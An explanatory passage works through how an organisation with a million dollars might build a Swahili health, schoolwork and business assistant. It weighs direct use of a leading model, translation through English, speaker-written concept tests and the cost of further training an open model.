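Suppose an organisation has a million dollars to build an assistant that helps Swahili speakers in Kenya and Tanzania with health questions, schoolwork and small businesses. Estimates of the number of Swahili speakers range from 80 million to Koyejo's 200 million, probably depending on how many second-language speakers they include. Swahili Wikipedia has only about 76,000 articles, many of them made with translation tools or bots. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so the penalty for its speakers should be far smaller than the 17-fold one.

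The organisation should start by using a leading shared model directly. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well on translated exams in Swahili as in English, so even perfect translation through English could recover less than one percent. Translation is still the right choice for health leaflets that already exist in English, but a Swahili-speaking nurse should check them because the medical study didn't include Swahili.

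If the assistant has to run on a cheaper open model, a cascade, which translates through English, becomes worth testing for schoolwork. It raised DeepSeek's Swahili score by 7.5 points. But the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly in Swahili and incorrectly through English, so the system should keep the original question to the end. Questions about food, family and symptoms should go to the model in Swahili.

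The organisation should spend the first $100,000 on paying speakers to write and grade a concept test, covering cooking, kinship and how people describe pain. If the leading model passes, the organisation can spend the rest on clinics or teachers. If it fails, $400,000 would buy 4 million words of new writing on the weak topics, at an assumed 10 cents a word. The computation to train a 70-billion-parameter model further on 40 billion tokens, a tenth of them Swahili, would cost only about $30,000 at the prices assumed for Latam-GPT. The organisation should keep the remaining money for repeating the test on each new model, and drop its own version as soon as a shared model does better.
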